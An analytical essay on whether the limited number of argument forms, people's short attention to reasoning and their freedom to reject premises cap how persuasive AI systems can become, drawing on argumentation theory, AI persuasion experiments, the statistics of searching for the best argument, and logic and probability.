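# Does the structure of argument limit how persuasive AI can be?

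## The question, and what would count as a limit

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication, without force or payment. AI systems have become good enough at it that people now argue over how persuasive they could become. Some expect machines that persuade far better than any human, while others doubt that any speaker, human or machine, could be much more persuasive than skilled humans already are.

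Suppose a city proposes to charge drivers for entering its centre, and a resident rates her agreement at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI system chats with her and tries to raise that number. It can give her reasons she had not considered, such as that a similar charge shortened bus journeys in another city, or that the money would pay for a tram line. Or it can describe the same facts differently. Instead of saying that one household in ten would pay the charge, it can say that nine in ten would pay nothing, which sounds much better. The dispute is over whether there is a limit to how far giving reasons can raise her number, and whether the limit for redescribing the facts is much higher.

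### The ceiling argument and its rival

The case for a ceiling on argument runs as follows.

1. Arguments come in a finite number of schemas, which are recurring patterns of reasoning that can hold many different contents. Argument from expert opinion is one, argument from a similar case another.
2. People can follow only short arguments.
3. Reasoning always leaves a listener free to reject a premise.
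4. So argument, however clever the arguer, cannot persuade people much beyond what skilled humans already achieve.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, and its premises come from separate literatures. In the resident's example, the point about bus journeys is an argument from a similar case. She can follow it because it has only a couple of steps, and she can reject it by denying that the other city is much like hers. She would have the same options against a more intelligent arguer.

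*Sophistry on Steroids?*, a draft paper on persuasive AI by the philosopher Robin McKenna, comes closest to the conclusion. McKenna finds it far from obvious that AI will ever persuade significantly better than humans do, because there may be limits on how persuadable people are. McKenna bases this on evidence that people check speakers for signs of bad faith, rather than on a count of schemas. The draft also quotes a claim close to premise 3 from a 2023 paper by Bai and colleagues, who wrote that success in political persuasion lies "ultimately in the hands of the person receiving the persuasive appeal".

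The opposing claim is that premises 1 to 3 do not limit framing and rhetoric, which therefore have a far higher ceiling. Rhetoric here means the choice of wording, order, speaker, story and emotional appeal, as distinct from the reasons given. The sentence about nine households in ten contains no inference, so it uses up no schema and there is nothing long to follow. Rejecting a premise does not help the resident either, because if she accepts that one household in ten would pay, she has already accepted that nine in ten would not. On this view, an AI that could try thousands of wordings might find some that work much better than any a human speaker has found.

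These two claims are separable. Someone could accept the ceiling on argument and think that rhetoric soon reaches a ceiling too. Someone could also reject the ceiling on argument without appealing to rhetoric, which is roughly what *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) does. It compares a persuader to a financial market maker, who enables trades that both buyers and sellers want and keeps a small cut. A persuader can look for an action that benefits both parties, then show the listener true evidence that it would benefit her. An AI could be superhumanly good at finding such actions, so Binder treats honest persuasion as a lower bound on what AI could do, and expects that bound to be well above human level for a sufficiently intelligent system.

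This is consistent with premises 1 to 3. "This would be good for you, and here is the evidence" is a short argument of a familiar kind, and the listener can check it. But the step to 4 also assumes that skilled humans already achieve most of what short, familiar arguments can achieve, which may be false if the hard part is finding the right thing to propose. Binder's reasoning does depend on overlapping interests, so it offers little help to an AI trying to persuade the resident to support a charge that would leave her worse off.

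### Three kinds of limit

People who disagree about a "limit" on persuasion may mean different things by the word. One is a limit on messages. Perhaps even the most persuasive text an AI could send the resident would raise her rating only to 45. A second is a limit on search. A text that would raise her rating to 90 might exist, but no feasible process would find it. A third is the limit outside the laboratory, where the resident may never open the chat window, or may hear the other side's case the next morning.

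*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used search. The researchers trained a reward model, a second AI system that predicted how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading system produced at least twelve candidate replies, and the reward model picked the one it rated highest. This added 2.3 points to the average shift on a 100-point scale with open-source models, but only about 0.6 with commercial models, which their developers had already trained heavily. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies were more alike, which gave the reward model less to choose from. The small gain may therefore reflect a lack of variety among the candidates, so it is weak evidence about how good the best possible reply would have been.

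Each effect measured in such experiments shows that the limit on how persuasive messages can be is at least that high. Failing to find a more persuasive message doesn't show that the limit has been reached.

The current evidence for AI's persuasiveness looks least impressive outside the laboratory. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems beat champion debaters, but they note that the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and that people outside a paid survey rarely give such sustained attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, goes further and says that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention. Simon also reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion would cost between $48 and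 $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional campaigning. That is a real saving, but not a dramatic increase in influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, contrasts the strong experimental results with a lack of evidence that AI persuasion is working outside experiments.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, considers the same mismatch and ranks present AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional. That is two tiers below "genuinely superhuman persuasion", which would be meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects. The ranking is low partly because Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and founding new ideologies, and 15 minutes of text chat tests very little of that.

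The ceiling argument is about a limit on how persuasive a message can be. The absence of visible AI persuasion in elections or markets is therefore poor evidence of such a limit, because a message that nobody reads may still be persuasive.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

Suppose the AI offers the resident £50 to change her answer to 80, or threatens to publish her browsing history unless she does. The number may go up, but nobody would say the AI had persuaded her. According to a Cato Institute review of her book on incentives, Ruth Grant treats coercion, bargaining and persuasion each as a form of power, and puts incentives under bargaining. If the AI tells the resident, truthfully, that the tram would save her £50 a year, it is still persuading, because the saving is a reason for her to agree and not a payment for her answer.

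Manipulation is harder to separate from persuasion. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, follows Daniel O'Keefe in defining persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication while that person keeps some measure of freedom. A manipulator bypasses that freedom. Many philosophers think that AI systems have no intentions, so in the draft on persuasive AI McKenna assigns the intention to whoever deploys the system. Simon says that a persuader gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas a manipulator deceives them instead. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, says that distinguishing manipulation from persuasion, coercion and physical force is both important and difficult.

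Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) surveys definitions of it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, and as pressure. Defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are hard for the victim to miss. Framing is a disputed case. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who deliberately picks the first wording can argue that no wording is neutral. The entry replies that a passenger on a packed train can't avoid bumping into people either, but this doesn't excuse him if he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing doors.

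The boundary between persuasion and manipulation matters less for the question of limits than it does for ethics. A rating scale records a change in someone's view whether it came from a sound reason, a well-chosen phrase or a lie, so measured effects of "persuasion" include the effects of any manipulation in the conversation.

The line between argument and rhetoric is also blurred, and it matters more because the rival claim depends on it. Aristotle, in his *Rhetoric*, distinguished three means of persuasion that speakers can build into what they say: their own character, the frame of mind into which they put the audience, and proof or apparent proof. Putting an audience into a frame of mind can involve argument too, because on Aristotle's account emotion depends on what people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* gives the example of anger, which Aristotle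 defines as a painful desire for revenge for an undeserved slight. To make an audience angry, a speaker must therefore get its members to believe that someone has slighted them and had no right to do so, a claim they can deny. If the AI tries to make the resident angry at commuters who use her street as a short cut, she can answer that they don't use it that way.

A speaker's character persuades in a similar way. Speakers who show competence, virtue and goodwill give listeners reason to trust their advice, and Aristotle thought this mattered most on questions that no exact criterion can settle. Being persuaded by such a speaker is close to accepting an argument from expert opinion.

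A persuader can also give reasons in a form that doesn't look like an argument. McKenna starts from Mitchell and Douglas's definition, on which persuasion is rational when the persuader gives only reasons and the listener changes her mind because she recognises them. McKenna questions the assumption that a persuader must state those reasons. A film of a factory farm with almost no commentary gives its viewers reasons to object to factory farming, and spelling them out would weaken the film. Conversely, a speaker can state only true facts in a flat voice and still slant the case by leaving out other relevant facts.

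Much rhetoric contains premises that a listener can reject, so premise 3 still applies to it. For the rival claim to hold, some device must change people's judgement without asserting anything they could deny. Logically equivalent wordings, like the surgeon's, are the clearest candidates.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of the recent experiments use ratings like the resident's. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had UK adults rate their agreement with political statements, talk for two to ten turns with an AI that had instructions to argue for a set position, and then rate the statements again. Comparing each person's two ratings would not be enough, since someone who spends ten minutes thinking about road charges may change her answer with no help from anyone. So the researchers also need a control group that has no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is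 then

average final rating of the persuaded group − average final rating of the control group.

If people who start at 30 end at 42 after talking to the AI, and similar people in the control group end at 32, the effect is 10 percentage points. Ratings from before the conversation let the researchers adjust for where each person started. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used what they call an active control, in which people also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral, non-political topic. This kept any effect of chatting itself from being counted as persuasion.

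Points and percentages are easy to confuse in this literature. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points, or 41%, further than a 200-word message from the same model did. The scale also stops at 100, so someone at 30 can rise by 70 points and someone at 90 by only 10. A small effect among people who mostly agree already may therefore be due more to the limited room left on the scale than to weak persuasion.

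Researchers test whether a change lasts by asking the same people again. One month after the 2025 conversations, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. The 2026 team waited five to ten months, and among the people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The remaining effect is still informative because, as Hackenburg and colleagues argue, careless answers or attempts to please the researchers can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months.

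An average effect also doesn't show who moved. Suppose a hundred residents all start at 30 and the average effect is 10 points. All of them could have moved to 40, which would leave every one still opposed to the charge. The average would be the same if eighty didn't move and twenty went to 80, giving the AI twenty firm supporters. It would also be the same if thirty rose by 50 points, fifty turned further against the charge and fell by 10, and twenty didn't move. Simon likens a shift of this size to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. That describes the first case, but the average alone can't show which case occurred.

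Counting people who change sides helps a little. Among participants in the 2026 experiments who initially opposed the persuader's position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. But this count treats a move from 48 to 52 the same as a move from 10 to 90. The difference matters for any claim about a ceiling, because a few people could change their views greatly even if the average change had a low cap. The total matters most to a campaign that needs half a million votes, but the average is irrelevant to someone who needs one particular official to say yes.

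## Whether a finite stock of argument forms limits what can be argued

The ceiling argument starts from the claim that arguments come in a finite number of schemas. Scholars have been listing those schemas since Aristotle, and the lists are short. Even if the lists are roughly right, they don't show that having few forms limits how persuasive an argument can be.

### The catalogues

Book II, chapter 23 of Aristotle's *Rhetoric* has 27 numbered lines of argument in a common English edition, plus an unnumbered one that draws conclusions from the meaning of someone's name. One argues from the more likely to the less likely, as in "if even the gods don't know everything, humans certainly don't." Another argues from consequences, so a speaker can defend education because it makes people wise or oppose it because it makes them unpopular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Variety of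 topoi in the Rhetoric* notes that some entries, such as turning an opponent's words back on him, are only strategic advice.

The best-known modern catalogue of schemas, which argumentation theorists usually call "schemes", is in Walton, Reed and Macagno's *Argumentation Schemes* (2008). It includes argument from expert opinion, from analogy, from sign and from sunk costs, as well as the slippery slope. In a later paper with the same title, Macagno, Walton and Reed (2017) say that they draft a pattern, try it on many real arguments and adjust it until it describes them well. Each schema has critical questions, which are standard questions for testing any argument of that kind.

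Wagemans's Periodic Table of Arguments starts from theory instead. Wagemans (2019), in *Four Basic Argument Forms*, assumes that an argument consists of a conclusion and one premise, that each has a subject and a predicate, and that the two must share exactly one of these terms. Two forms follow directly:

- **Same subject.** The suspect was driving fast, because he left a long trace of rubber on the road.
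- **Same predicate.** Cycling on the grass is forbidden, because walking on the grass is forbidden.

Some arguments don't seem to fit, such as "We only use 10% of our brain, because Einstein said so". Wagemans handles them by treating a whole statement as the subject and adding "is true" as a predicate. The example becomes "That we only use 10% of our brain is true, because Einstein said it", so its two halves share a subject. This adds two more forms, one with a shared subject and one with a shared predicate. The premise and the conclusion can also each state a fact, a value or a policy, so each of the four forms has nine combinations, which gives the table's 36 types.

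Walton doesn't claim that his catalogue is complete. According to *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020), he and Macagno concede that a later classification of theirs leaves out some linguistic arguments. The 36 boxes in Wagemans's periodic table cover every combination that his assumptions allow, but the table has no box for an argument that breaks those assumptions.

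Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, in *Revisiting Computational Models of Argument Schemes* (2018), tested Walton's schemas and the periodic table on the first Clinton–Trump debate of 2016. Trained annotators classified 491 of the debate's 505 inferences (97%) under Walton's 60 main schemas. They left 85 unclassified when using the periodic table, partly because it is designed for arguments with one premise and speakers often give several. Argument from example was the most common of Walton's schemas, with 81 uses, while argument from expert opinion, a favourite among scholars, appeared three times.

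So the first premise holds up well, at least for one political debate. But the number of schemas varies widely between classifications. Macagno and colleagues describe one modern system with three basic schemas, another with nine and another with 21, while Cicero had 20. *Argument Schemes and Argument Mining* puts the 2008 catalogue at 96, depending on how one counts subtypes. Argument from popular opinion alone has at least ten subtypes in the list that *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) reproduces, including snob appeal and an appeal to common folks. A speaker can use the same arguments however they are classified, so the number of schemas can't be what limits persuasion.

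### One schema in full

Suppose the AI tells the resident that a transport economist, Professor Lee, says the road charge will shorten journeys. This is an argument from expert opinion. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, gives the schema in its 2008 form, which in slightly plainer words is:

- **Major premise:** E is an expert in a subject that includes claim A.
- **Minor premise:** E says that A is true.
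- **Conclusion:** A is true.

Six critical questions go with it.

| Critical question | What it asks | What the resident could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is E as an expert? | Has Lee published anything on road charges? |
| Field | Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to? | Is Lee's field traffic, or taxation? |
| Opinion | What did E say that implies A? | Did Lee say "will" or "might"? |
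| Trustworthiness | Is E personally reliable? | Does the tram company pay Lee? |
| Consistency | Does A fit with what other experts say? | Do other transport economists agree? |
| Backup evidence | Does E's claim rest on evidence? | Which cities did Lee study? |

The schema is defeasible, meaning its premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. On Walton's account, once the resident asks one of these questions, she no longer has to accept the conclusion unless the AI answers adequately. If it does, the argument stands again until her next question, and each good answer strengthens it. Walton adds that asking some questions is enough to defeat an argument, while others need evidence behind them. A question hinting that Lee is corrupt would presumably need evidence.

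The questions also show that a listener can resist an argument without rejecting a premise. The resident can accept that Lee is an expert and that Lee said it, and still doubt the conclusion because the tram company pays Lee. Walton calls such an objection an undercutter, a term from the philosopher John Pollock, because it attacks the link between premises and conclusion. In Pollock's example, someone sees an object that looks red, then learns that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a good reason to think so.

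### Few forms, many arguments

Argument from expert opinion is a schema with blanks for the expert, the subject and the claim, and each way of filling them in gives a different argument. Discovering a new fact creates new arguments without adding any schema.

Speakers can also chain schemas together, using the conclusion of one argument as a premise of the next. The AI might cite Lee for the claim that a charge shortened journeys in another city, then argue by analogy that it would do the same here, then argue from that consequence that the council should adopt it. With 60 schemas, the number of possible sequences of five is

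60⁵ = 777,600,000,

or about 778 million, before anyone fills in the content. Many of these sequences would make no sense, because the conclusion of one schema won't always serve as a premise for the next. On the other hand, the figure leaves out arguments that branch, with several lines of support for one conclusion. People can't follow chains of unlimited length, of course, and Aristotle already warned speakers that reasoning from too far back makes an argument obscure. But even chains of two give 3,600 patterns, each open to any content.

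A finite number of argument forms doesn't by itself imply that persuasion is limited. People can find new arguments using a small number of schemas, just as they can say new things in English using a small number of sentence patterns.

### The best of a billion arguments

A defender of the ceiling can accept all this and reply that the resident will hear only a handful of arguments, so persuasion depends on how good the best one is, however many mediocre ones there are. This is a better version of the claim, and simple statistics show what it implies.

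Suppose the AI writes N different arguments for the charge, and that their persuasive effects follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Let μ be the average effect and σ the standard deviation, which measures how much the arguments differ from one another. If the AI can tell which argument is best, that argument's expected effect is

μ + z × σ,

where z depends only on N. It is about 3.2 for a thousand arguments, 4.9 for a million and 6.1 for a billion. Very good arguments become rare so quickly under a bell curve that writing a thousand times as many, a billion instead of a million, adds only 1.2 standard deviations.

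How much this is worth depends on σ. The best data come from political advertising. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments in which US campaigns tested 617 of their own ads on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. They had the complete archive of one testing company, so campaigns couldn't hide their failures. The average ad shifted vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, but by only 0.8 in the 2020 presidential race. The standard deviations of the ads' true effects, with sampling noise removed, were 1.4 and 0.3 points. (The article gave the first figure as 1.5, which the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* correct.)

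Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following.

| Ads tried | Standard deviations above the mean | Best ad, 2018 races | Best ad, 2020 presidential race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | about 7 points | 1.8 points |
| 1 million | 4.9 | about 9 points | 2.3 points |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | about 11 points | 2.6 points |

The campaigns in the archive tested several hundred ads in total, so the second row is roughly what a whole industry of professionals might find. An AI that tested a million times as many would find an ad about one and a half times as persuasive as theirs. That difference could decide a close election, but it wouldn't make the AI vastly more persuasive than the professionals.

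Ads are an imperfect stand-in for arguments. They include music, pictures and faces, so differences in how persuasive they are reflect rhetoric as well as reasons. Unlike an AI in conversation, they also can't answer a viewer's objections.

The calculation also depends on several uncertain assumptions, starting with the assumption that effects follow a bell curve. A sample of 617 ads provides almost no information about what a one-in-a-billion ad would be like. If the features of a good argument multiplied each other's effects, so that a vivid example helped twice as much when the speaker was also trustworthy, arguments' effects would follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the effect has a bell curve. If that logarithm had a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of a thousand arguments would be about 5 times as persuasive as the median one, the best of a million 11 times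 and the best of a billion 21 times. Searching through more arguments would then help far more than the table suggests. It would help less than the table suggests if effects had a hard maximum, as they do on a scale that ends at 100.

The AI also has to identify the best argument it has written. Let ρ be the share of the variation in its test scores that reflects real differences between arguments rather than noise. If the noise is also normal, the expected gain from picking the top scorer shrinks from z × σ to z × σ × √ρ. With ρ at 0.1, the top scorer out of a billion is only about 1.9 standard deviations better than average, which is worse than the best of a thousand under perfect measurement. Good measurement takes many respondents. The ad archive used about 800 per ad, so testing a billion ads the same way would take 800 billion.

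An AI would have to predict people's reactions instead, as the reward model in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiment did. But if the reward model consistently overrates some kind of text, a longer search will find more of that text, and the highest-scoring result may rank first because of the model's error.

Picking the best of an AI's arguments also gains little if they all resemble one another, because they will tend to be about equally persuasive. When the candidates share three quarters of the variance in persuasiveness, the gain is half what it would be if they varied independently. This fits the small benefit that Hackenburg and colleagues got from choosing among commercial models' similar replies.

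On the other hand, if the AI can learn what made one batch of arguments work, it can make the next batch more persuasive on average, and the formula no longer applies. How much it can improve depends on whether what works in one setting also works in others. Hewitt and colleagues tested many popular theories about political ads, such as that ads work better if they are negative, include testimonials or present new facts. Together, these theories explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election, and features that predicted success in 2018 failed to do so in 2020. Campaigns could still learn what works this month by testing, but they would have to keep testing.

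The spread of average effects in an ad archive also doesn't measure how much an AI could gain by matching arguments to people. Suppose the bus argument moves only bus users and the tram argument moves only everyone else, each by 20 points. If half the city takes the bus, both arguments have an average effect of 10 points, so the spread between them is zero. But an AI that knew who took the bus could move everyone by 20 points by giving each person the argument that works on them.

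The better version of the finiteness claim has some merit, though not because there are few schemas. If the persuasive effects of arguments are roughly normally distributed and the AI searches blindly, even a vast search will find arguments only modestly better than those professionals already find. But nobody has measured the far tail of the distribution, where superhuman arguments would be.

### Learning the questions

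A finite stock of schemas might also matter by helping the listener. Someone who learns the six questions for expert opinion can ask them about any expert a persuader cites, however clever the persuader is. If each of 60 schemas had six questions, there would be 360 questions to learn, fewer than the words in a year of school vocabulary. Macagno and colleagues recommend something similar for a critic with no counterargument ready, who can go through the schema's questions to look for a weak point. Becker, in *Some Critical Questions about Critical Questions*, finds the approach easy to teach and use, but not fully satisfactory as a theory.

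To use the questions for a schema, people first have to recognise the schema, and Macagno and colleagues report that students often fail to understand how the types differ. Even experts disagree about borderline cases. When Clinton said in the 2016 debate that the wealthy should pay their fair share, one of Visser's annotators labelled the argument as practical reasoning and the other as argument from values. The lists of questions may also have gaps. *The assessment of argumentation from expert opinion* (2011) describes Walton's questions for arguments from expert opinion as useful but "fairly unsystematic", and Walton leaves open whether any such set is complete, because the right questions may depend on the setting.

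People may know the questions and still not ask them. Walton points out that laypeople tend to defer to experts and feel presumptuous challenging them, and that a clever sophist can exploit this.

I would guess that the most serious obstacle for most listeners is that a question helps them only to the extent that they can judge the answer.

If the resident asks whether other economists agree with Lee, the AI can name six who do, and she may not be able to tell whether they are typical. Good answers strengthen an argument, so her questions may help a well-informed persuader.

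In the closest large experiments, researchers taught people to recognise manipulation techniques. Psychologists call this method inoculation because people see a weakened example before they meet the real thing. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about emotional language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, the videos made viewers better at spotting these techniques. Recognition also improved by about 5% in a field study of 22,632 YouTube users, where the researchers ran videos as ads.

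The effects of lessons like these fade over time. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens et al., 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people, which found that texts and videos could still work after a month, while the effects of games wore off sooner. Reminders helped, which suggests that the effects faded partly because people forgot what they had learned.

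Viewers have many chances to use such training, since personal attacks made up 52 of the 505 inferences in the Clinton–Trump debate. But a viewer can recognise a personal attack and still think less of its target. The videos also teach the easy cases, where the technique itself is a warning sign. An appeal to an expert, by contrast, is often sound, so someone who recognises one still has to work out whether to believe that expert. The experiments support the modest claim that people can learn general defences, but the known effects are far too small to give them a reliable test for every argument.

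### Persuading without grasping the structure

If skill with schemas made speakers persuasive, some forms of argument should work much better than others. Na and DeDeo (*The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild*, 2022) looked for such differences on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. Their software sorted 1,506 words and phrases into six patterns of arguing, such as deduction, definitions and personal experience. Replies that mostly disputed the relevance of a point were 42% less likely to change a view than replies that mostly used causes and examples, and this held across topics from gun control to religion.

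The gap is small in absolute terms, because only about 1% of all replies changed anyone's view. If 1.2% of the better kind succeeded, then 0.7% of the worse kind did, so nearly all replies of both kinds failed. The patterns are also groups of words that match Walton's schemas only loosely. And because people chose how to argue, those who disputed relevance may have faced more stubborn opponents.

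De Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, asked whether a language model needs to understand the structure of arguments in order to persuade. They collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. In 28 of the debates with people, the model followed rules for educational debate that governed when it could assert something, challenge a claim or withdraw one. In the other ten, people debated ordinary ChatGPT. Of the participants who faced the rule-following model, 11% said they had changed their minds, against 3% with ChatGPT. Because there were so few debates, this difference reflects the responses of only a few people.

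Five professional annotators then identified the arguments in the transcripts and judged whether each had reasons behind it, whether those reasons were relevant and consistent, and how strong the argument was. Four language models did the same. De Wynter and Yuan compared the answers using a statistic on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The human annotators scored 0.86 with one another on these questions, while the models' agreement with them ranged from 0 to 0.6. The models often marked an argument as having no reasons when the annotators saw some. De Wynter and Yuan conclude that an agent can keep up a convincing debate without showing that it knows what it is talking about.

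The evidence for that is weaker than it seems. GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT debated people, while GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1 did the judging, so the study doesn't show any one model debating well and judging badly. GPT-4o also scored 0.6 on relevance and consistency, which is well above chance. All of these models are far behind those of late 2026, which may do much better on the same test. Labelling arguments is also a different skill from making them. A model could use schemas well and still be bad at naming their parts, just as most people speak grammatically but can't parse a sentence.

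The study suggests that persuading people with arguments doesn't require being able to analyse them. It leaves open whether better analysis would help. The rule-following model got slightly better results, which may mean that some command of structure helps.

Other research points to qualities that no catalogue of schemas includes. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, had three older language models reply to posts from Change My View, and compared the replies with human ones that had changed the poster's mind. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust in the poster, often opening with a phrase like the paper's title, but expressing trust was among the rarest features of the successful human replies. In 83% of cases, crowdworkers thought the model's reply was more likely than the human one to change the poster's view. However, they were guessing how someone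 else would react, and the posters never saw the models' replies.

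## What logic can and cannot make a listener accept

The resident could accept both premises of the argument from Professor Lee's expertise and still doubt its conclusion, because experts are sometimes wrong. Other arguments don't allow this. Suppose the AI tells her that the charge exempts every driver with a disabled parking permit, and that her mother is such a driver. If both statements are true, the charge must exempt her mother. Philosophers call an argument valid when its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false.

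A persuader can make almost any argument valid by adding a premise. If the AI adds that everything Lee says about traffic is true, then Lee's prediction of shorter journeys implies that journeys will be shorter. This helps the AI very little, since the resident can now apply the same doubt to the new premise. Premise 3 of the ceiling argument says that reasoning always leaves a listener free to reject a premise. Valid arguments are still the best test of this claim, because they leave her the fewest other ways to avoid accepting the conclusion.

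### Accept the conclusion or give up a premise

Suppose the resident believes that people should pay for the harm they do to others, and that driving into the centre harms others. The AI points out that people should therefore pay to drive into the centre, which she has always denied. The argument is valid and she accepts both premises, but she can still reject the conclusion. She might decide that the first premise was wrong, because it would also mean she should pay for giving a colleague a cold.

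The philosopher Gilbert Harman distinguished implication, which is a relation between statements, from inference, which is a change in what someone believes. *Logic and Reasoning* (Harman 1984) argues that someone who believes p and "if p then q", but finds q absurd, should give up one of those beliefs instead of accepting q. *Change in View* (Harman 1986) therefore offers only a cautious rule connecting logic to belief, which is that when one's beliefs immediately imply something, this "can be a reason to believe" it.

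A listener might also accept every premise and still not draw the conclusion. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise grants that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but it won't grant that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise agrees, then asks why it must accept the conclusion given those three. Achilles adds a fourth premise to deal with that, then a fifth, and some months later they have reached a thousand and one steps, with millions to go.

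Harman agrees with a common reading of the story, that drawing a conclusion from premises takes a readiness that no further premise can supply. An AI therefore can't force a listener to make an inference by adding premises. In practice this limit protects almost nobody, because people draw simple inferences without effort. If the resident agrees that permit holders are exempt and that her mother holds a permit, she will conclude that her mother is exempt. To resist a simple valid argument like this one, she would have to doubt a premise.

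A listener may be right to reject an argument even if she can't say what is wrong with it. Sceptics argue that nobody can be certain that physical objects exist, since a dream or a malicious demon could produce the same experiences. G. E. Moore, in *Proof of an External World* (reprinted in 1962), replied by holding up his hands, saying "Here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluding that external objects exist. In a companion essay, he examined Bertrand Russell's reasons for denying that Moore could know for certain that the thing in front of him was a pencil. Moore found four assumptions in them and agreed with three, but he was more certain that he knew it was a pencil than that any one of the four was true, "let alone all four".

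*On Behalf of the Fool* (Martin, 1996) sets out a similar pair of arguments. The sceptic says that David Hume's principles about knowledge are true, and that if they are true, Moore doesn't know that the pencil exists. The sceptic concludes that Moore doesn't know this. Moore accepts the "if" statement but argues that he does know that the pencil exists, so the principles are false. Moore said that the two arguments were "equally good" as far as validity goes. Logic alone therefore doesn't settle which one to accept, and the listener has to ask whether she is surer that the principles are true or that Moore knows the pencil exists.

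Common sense need not always prevail over a philosophical argument. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* disputes both the idea that common-sense claims are more plausible than philosophical ones and the rule that judgements about particular cases should outweigh general principles. People once found it obvious that the Earth stands still, and arguments helped change their minds.

Robert Nozick joked about what it would take to leave a listener no choice. In a passage from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), quoted in Schmidtz's *Robert Nozick* (2002), he says that a listener who doesn't mind being called "irrational" can skip away happily with his old belief. Even a listener with no possible answer to an argument might sit in silence, smiling. So perhaps, Nozick suggests, philosophers need arguments that set up such powerful reverberations in the brain that anyone who refuses the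 conclusion dies. He was making fun of the wish to coerce people with arguments. A lethal argument also wouldn't count as persuasion, because persuasion works without force.

### How doubts add up

People are rarely certain of an argument's premises. A listener is coherent if her degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. When premises imply a conclusion, it is true in every possible situation in which they are all true, and perhaps in others as well. So for a coherent listener who sees the implication,

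P(all the premises are true) ≤ P(the conclusion is true).

The logician Ernest Adams is known for a theorem that restates this in terms of doubt. The uncertainty of a statement is 1 minus its probability. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false. Therefore

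uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the uncertainties of the premises.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with establishing the result first, in 1966.

*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) illustrates the theorem with marks on a test. Someone who thinks it 90% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John, and 80% likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue, must think it at least 70% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. If the three are playing tennis instead, the same figures do not commit that person to any probability that Mary will beat Sue. Mary could beat John, John could beat Sue, and Sue could still beat Mary, so the argument isn't valid.

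For premises that are each 95% likely, the theorem guarantees the following.

| Number of premises | Least possible probability of the conclusion | The same, if the premises are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | about 90% |
| 5 | 75% | about 77% |
| 10 | 50% | about 60% |
| 20 | 0% | about 36% |

These are minimums. Twenty shaky premises give the resident no reason to think the conclusion false, and she may believe it on other grounds.

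A coherent listener can have the lowest confidence in the conclusion that logic allows if the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them. For each of ten premises, there is then a possible situation in which only that premise is false and the conclusion is also false. If she gives each of those ten situations a 5% chance, and the remaining 50% to a situation in which all the premises are true, she is 95% sure of each premise but only 50% sure of the conclusion.

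By the same theorem, if the resident is 99% sure that a conclusion is false, her doubts about the premises must add up to at least 99 percentage points. With ten premises, that is about 10 points each, so she can think every premise 90% likely, fail to name a bad one, and still coherently reject the conclusion. With two premises, she would have to think them about 50% likely on average, and she should be able to say what she finds so doubtful. Short arguments are therefore harder to resist in this way than long ones.

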